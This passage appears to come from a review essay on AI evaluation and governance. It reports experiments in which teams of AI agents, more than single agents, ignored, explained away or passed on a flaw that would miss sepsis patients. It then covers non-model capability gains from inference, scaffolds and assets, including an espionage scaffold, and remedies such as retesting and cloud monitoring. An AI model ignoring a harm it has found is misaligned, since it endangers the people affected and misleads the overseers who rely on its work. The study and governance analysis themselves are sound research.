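On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview dropped the least, by 3 points, while the other models dropped by 12 to 17. So neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicted how its teams would behave on another.

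The main explanation for the sepsis results is diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test all of it on real data. When they did find that it would miss sick patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, though, and it was much weaker on the news task.

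Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Putting one agent in charge of safety raised the teams' score by 26 points. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15, and the two together raised it by 32, which more than closed the gap. The specification, itself a cognitive artifact, hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts of it.

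All five models came from Anthropic, and the teams that cut costs were pursuing a goal they had been given. Their behaviour resembles carelessness in an office, and none of it is scheming. It still shows that testing a single agent's disposition can mislead testers about a team with the same weights. As in the lower-bound formula, the worst behaviour testers see is only a lower bound on how badly the models can behave, because testers try only some situations.

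### Rules for what surrounds the model

Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better base model, and divide them into three types.

Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs. One new technique let a Chinese open model with 4 billion weights match OpenAI's larger o3-mini.

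Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds, teams of agents and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the category is broader than artifacts. Google's Big Sleep, for example, gave a model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for espionage. Once people know how to build a scaffold, the design can spread freely, unlike a company's private weights.

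Asset gain comes from things the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified list of software flaws. The developer can't easily test for this gain, but few people hold such assets.

All three can make it harder for a developer to find out what its model can do. Goemans and colleagues also expect problems from robots, from large numbers of AI systems interacting, and from continual learning, in which a model's weights change as people use it. Continual learning would make models more like human readers, whose brains change along with their tools. A test of the original weights would then go out of date because the weights had changed, as well as because the tools had.

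Ord differs from Goemans and colleagues on how inference affects the threat from open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they are making different comparisons. Ord thinks these models become less dangerous if the user has to pay for a lot of inference, and they are less of a threat than equally capable models that don't need it. Goemans and colleagues worry that inference lets open models catch up with the best private ones, which makes them more of a threat than they would be if extra inference didn't work.

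Some of the remedies in the paper improve on current testing. Developers could share techniques with each other and with outside testers, and work with national security agencies that hold restricted assets. They could watch public leaderboards and code repositories for new scaffolds, then retest models already in use. They could also try to forecast $\Delta$. Forecasting is most promising for inference, where performance tends to improve along a fairly smooth curve. It is harder for scaffolds because they depend on someone having a good idea.

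Other remedies apply to people and organisations besides the model's developer, or to more than one model at a time:

| Remedy | What it would involve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| System governance | Companies that build unusually capable products on someone else's model test them and add safeguards | Finding those few among a huge number of products |
| Entity governance | Rules for how an AI company as a whole manages risk | Can become box-ticking, and doesn't reach open models well |
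| Agent governance | Identity numbers for agents, and limits on what they can access and do | Tests of how agents interact are still immature |
| Cloud governance | Cloud companies check who their customers are and look for suspicious use | Privacy, cost and the law |
| Societal resilience | Better defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA | Reduces the damage rather than the misuse itself |

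Cloud governance comes closest to a threshold on inference. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that commercial technology already supports fifteen of them. But the ratings assume that the cloud company cooperates, and none of the twenty would be adequate against a determined state running its own models.

Goemans and colleagues want rules about systems to supplement rules about models, not replace them. They consider the objection that the base model is still the main constraint. Big Sleep and most other impressive agents used models at or near the frontier, so perhaps regulators should keep watching only the best models. They reply that scaffolds can let more people do something dangerous, even if the most capable system is still built on the best model.

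How much the objection matters depends on which models gain most from tools. If strong models do, the gap between models widens, and a threshold on the model still identifies the most capable ones, although it understates what they can do. If weaker models gain more, some below the threshold will catch up with models above it. The evidence is mixed. Goemans and colleagues think simple tools help strong models less and complex systems help them more. In Li and colleagues' experiment, mid-tier models gained most from skill files, but a weaker model with the files only just caught up with a stronger one without them. That suggests tools can lift a model by a tier or so, but rarely from the bottom to the top. Regulators who worry about AI doing things that no AI could do before should therefore concentrate on the newest models. Those who worry about more people being able to do what is already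 possible also need to watch models a tier below, especially after someone publishes a better scaffold.

A second objection is that most of the alternatives are premature, and that a patchwork of weak rules could waste effort. Goemans and colleagues concede that some may prove unworkable, but would rather find out now than after rules about models have failed. Retesting released models with new scaffolds needs the least preparation, because developers already have the tests. If a retest goes badly, a company can restrict a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded.
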